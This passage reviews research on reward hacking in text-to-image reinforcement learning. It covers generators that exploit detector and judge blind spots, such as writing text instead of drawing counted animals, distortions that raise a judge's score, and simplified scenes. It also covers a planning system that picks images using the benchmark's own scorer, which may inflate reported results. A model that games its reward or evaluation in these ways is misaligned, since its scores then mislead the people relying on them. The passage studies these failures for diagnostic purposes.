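GenEval's simple prompts never ask for scenes with many objects, so the reward didn't cover the ability to generate them, and the generator lost it. Partial credit probably isn't the cause, although the result looks like dropping the hard part. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that Flow-GRPO penalizes moving away from the original model to limit this sort of damage. But such a penalty compares the trained model with the original only on the training prompts, so it offers little protection on other kinds of prompts.

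The GenEval-trained generator also drew maps and jackets floating in mid-air. Tang and colleagues blame the reward's reliance on a detector, which makes mistakes when one object partly hides another. A floating object is probably easier to detect.

### A reward for spatial relations

FLUX improved on every test in the table after training on SpatialScore. GPT-4o scored the TIIF-Bench images and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the UniGenBench++ images, so these gains don't depend on SpatialScore's own scores. Only DPG-Bench's "other" category fell, from 89.5 to 86.4.

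Of these rewards, SpatialScore is also the closest to being strict about relational goals, since it seems to apply most of its penalty at the first wrong relation. But the comparison with GenEval can't show that strictness caused the gains, because the prompts, the judge and the rule for combining the parts all differed. With SpatialScore, FLUX trained on long prompts with several relations, and each image got one overall score. With the GenEval reward, it trained on short prompts, and the parts were checked separately.

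### What detectors and judges overlook

Hong and colleagues looked more closely at what generators exploit by training Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate images, on several rewards. They rewarded fidelity to the prompt with an object detector, Grounding DINO, and with a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Another reward came from HPS, a preference scorer. They used VQAScore only as an outside measure, so the study doesn't show how a generator would exploit it.

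Each reward rose when the generator trained on it, but most of the other measures didn't. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned judge produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours and images that matched the prompt less well. VQAScore didn't rise steadily under any of the rewards. Training on each reward also led to structural errors, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

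To test whether the rewards could detect such errors, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one clean and one distorted. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the fine-tuned judge in 149. When the scores differed, the clean image usually scored higher, in 46 of 59 pairs for the detector and 39 of 53 for the judge. The rewards therefore mostly failed to detect distortion rather than favouring it, so realism declined mainly because the rewards didn't score it.

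There were exceptions, such as "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", for which the fine-tuned judge gave the clean image 0.60 and the distorted one 1.0. A generator that learned to produce such distortions because they raised the score would be exploiting the judge's error.

DDPO, a 2023 method for training image generators by reinforcement learning, used a reward that compared the prompt with a vision-language model's caption for the image. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to exploit the reward by writing text in the image instead of drawing the right number. An all-or-nothing reward wouldn't have prevented this, because the written words could make the caption match the whole prompt, but a detector that counted the animals would have caught it.

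Hong and colleagues add a reward called ArtifactReward to counter the distortions. It is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. They used an automatic search with about 200 example images to refine the wording of the question until the model separated clean images from distorted ones more reliably. ArtifactReward scored the clean image above the distorted one in about 80% of the pairs, compared with 53% for HPS.

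The next table shows what happened when they added it to the other rewards. GPT-4o rated images from the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Match with prompt | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
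| HPS and detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case and changed the match with the prompt only slightly. The ratings suggest that the original problem was less widespread than the sample images imply. Even without ArtifactReward, the fine-tuned judge improved realism, and so did all the rewards with the smaller version of Janus-Pro. ArtifactReward is a judge that answers a question about the image, so a generator could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

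### Adding rewards together

The generator matched prompts better when trained on both HPS and the detector than on either alone, probably because each reward limits what the generator can gain by exploiting the other. But a gain on one reward can still make up for a loss on the other.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, measured how much training on a single reward can lower the others. After 400 steps of training on CLIP similarity alone, the CLIP score rose by 7.3%, while two human-preference scores fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. A designer can add the preference scores to the reward, but choosing a weight for each takes a lot of trial and error.

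Ba and colleagues attribute reward hacking partly to the use of one target for all prompts, even though some prompts allow much higher scores than others. In the simplest loss they discuss, the weighted rewards are subtracted from a constant target. That constant doesn't affect the gradient, so it can't explain the hacking by itself. More plausibly, training keeps pushing for a higher score after the generator can no longer raise it by making better images.

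Their method compares images on each reward separately instead of using fixed weights. One image beats another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. For each prompt, the images that no other image beats form the Pareto front, and training moves the scores of the remaining images towards it. This protects against lowering one reward without raising another, but it doesn't require every reward to be high. An attractive picture that lacks the blue sphere can be on the front if no other picture is as attractive.

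Ba and colleagues also propose a stricter way to report results, which is to count the share of images that beat a baseline on every reward at once. With their method, 48.0% of images did so on two rewards but only 17.1% on four. If each reward were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the shares would be 25% and about 6%. The method therefore does much better than chance, but most images still failed to improve on at least one of the four rewards, which would not be visible from a rise in each reward's average.

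### Higher scores on GenEval 2

By late 2026, reported scores on GenEval 2 had risen sharply. In *Look Back to Move Forward*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a Soft-TIFA geometric mean of 84.3, compared with 29.0 for the image generator alone. They trained a planner called GenRevisit and left the generator, Qwen-Image-2512, unchanged. GenRevisit is a vision-language model that requests an image and then requests edits to correct its errors. It may use up to five images per prompt. A judge scores every image part by part, and the system submits the one with the highest geometric mean.

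The judge inside this loop uses the same model and formula as GenEval 2's official scorer, so GenRevisit knows each image's test score before choosing which to submit. This can inflate the result even if the planner never learns to fool the judge. Suppose the judge passes a faulty image 10% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of five faulty images is

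1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Real errors on similar images are correlated, and the system used only 2.6 images per prompt on average, so the true effect is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues scored the submitted images again with the official program and got practically the same result. Rescoring can reveal a calculation mistake, but not an error that the judge makes every time.

GenRevisit scored 98.4% on the original GenEval, compared with 74.0% for the generator alone. This is better evidence because GenEval relies on an object detector, so quirks of the question-answering judge can't easily explain the gain. However, GenEval's prompts are much simpler, and people still haven't checked the 84.3 result.

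GenRevisit's training reward gives generous partial credit because it adds the number of parts that pass to a quarter of the geometric mean of the part scores. For a ten-part prompt, an image with nine perfect parts and one scored at 0.05 earns about 9.2 out of a possible 10.25. The planner still has little incentive to stop there, because the system submits the best image so far. A failed edit doesn't lower the reward, so trying again is worthwhile while the budget lasts. Keeping earlier images can therefore remove much of the incentive to stop short, even without a stricter way of combining the part scores.

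In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained the generator using a vision-language critic. The critic identifies an error in an image and writes two descriptions that are identical except that one has the requested detail and the other has the error. The generator learns from the difference between them. On Qwen-Image-2512, the geometric mean rose from 31.8 to 49.0.

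A second judge from another model family, InternVL3.5, also scored the images to test whether this gain depended on one judge. The score it gave rose from 48.8 to 62.8. A second judge can expose a generator that has learned one model's quirks, but it can't detect errors that both judges make or changes that its questions don't cover.

A separate test looked for such changes. Li and colleagues told the critic to favour sunsets, cold light or a vintage-film look in its descriptions, then measured how often the trained generator added that style to images without being asked. The following results are for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the critic that favoured sunsets:

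| Generator | Geometric mean | Images with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.6 | 2.2% |
| Trained on the correction alone | 30.2 | 2.4% |
| Trained on the correction and some of the critic's other changes | 28.2 | 95.4% |

The last generator put a sunset in almost every picture and still scored far above the original, because Soft-TIFA doesn't penalise lighting that nobody requested. The researchers planted this bias through the critic's descriptions, not through a reward, but the result still shows how much an image can change without a large effect on the score. Such a probe can find only the styles that someone thinks to look for.

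Scores for the parts of a prompt and for the whole prompt can also move in opposite directions. In *UniEvo-VL*, Wu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator with a critic's feedback. In one set-up, the share of parts that a Gemini judge marked correct rose from 81.7% to 82.2%, while the Soft-TIFA geometric mean fell from 32.6 to 32.4. These changes are small and come from different judges, so they are weak evidence of a trade-off. When Wu and colleagues kept only the feedback that led to a successful correction, both measures rose.

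### The missing comparison of aggregators

No published experiment appears to have changed only the aggregator (average, geometric mean, minimum, product or all-or-nothing) while training the same image generator with the same judge, questions and prompts. The closest evidence comes from the comparisons with language models, most of which were close to ties.

As a comparison for their own method, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 by reinforcement learning, with the share of satisfied questions as the reward. The geometric mean, a stricter measure, fell from 31.8 to 27.4 with one image per prompt but rose to about 38 with four. Training on an average reward can therefore improve a stricter measure, provided the method has several images to compare. Without a matching run on a stricter reward, it is unclear whether the average reward limited the generator's improvement.

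The same gap makes it hard to find a clear case of a generator dropping the hard part of a prompt for partial credit. In such a case, a judge would correctly mark that part as missing, and the success rate for that part would fall or stay flat while the total reward rose. Simpler scenes and objects left out of images for long prompts don't meet this standard, because the rewards either failed to detect the loss or didn't measure it.

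In GenRevisit, by contrast, the hardest parts improved along with the easier ones, even though the reward is close to a count of the parts. Compared with the generator alone, the average score rose from 58.1 to 92.5 for positions, from 66.9 to 90.3 for counts and from 22.1 to 53.9 for verbs. Verbs still score much lower, but some of the gap may be due to judging errors, because Soft-TIFA's judge has marked many correctly drawn actions as wrong.
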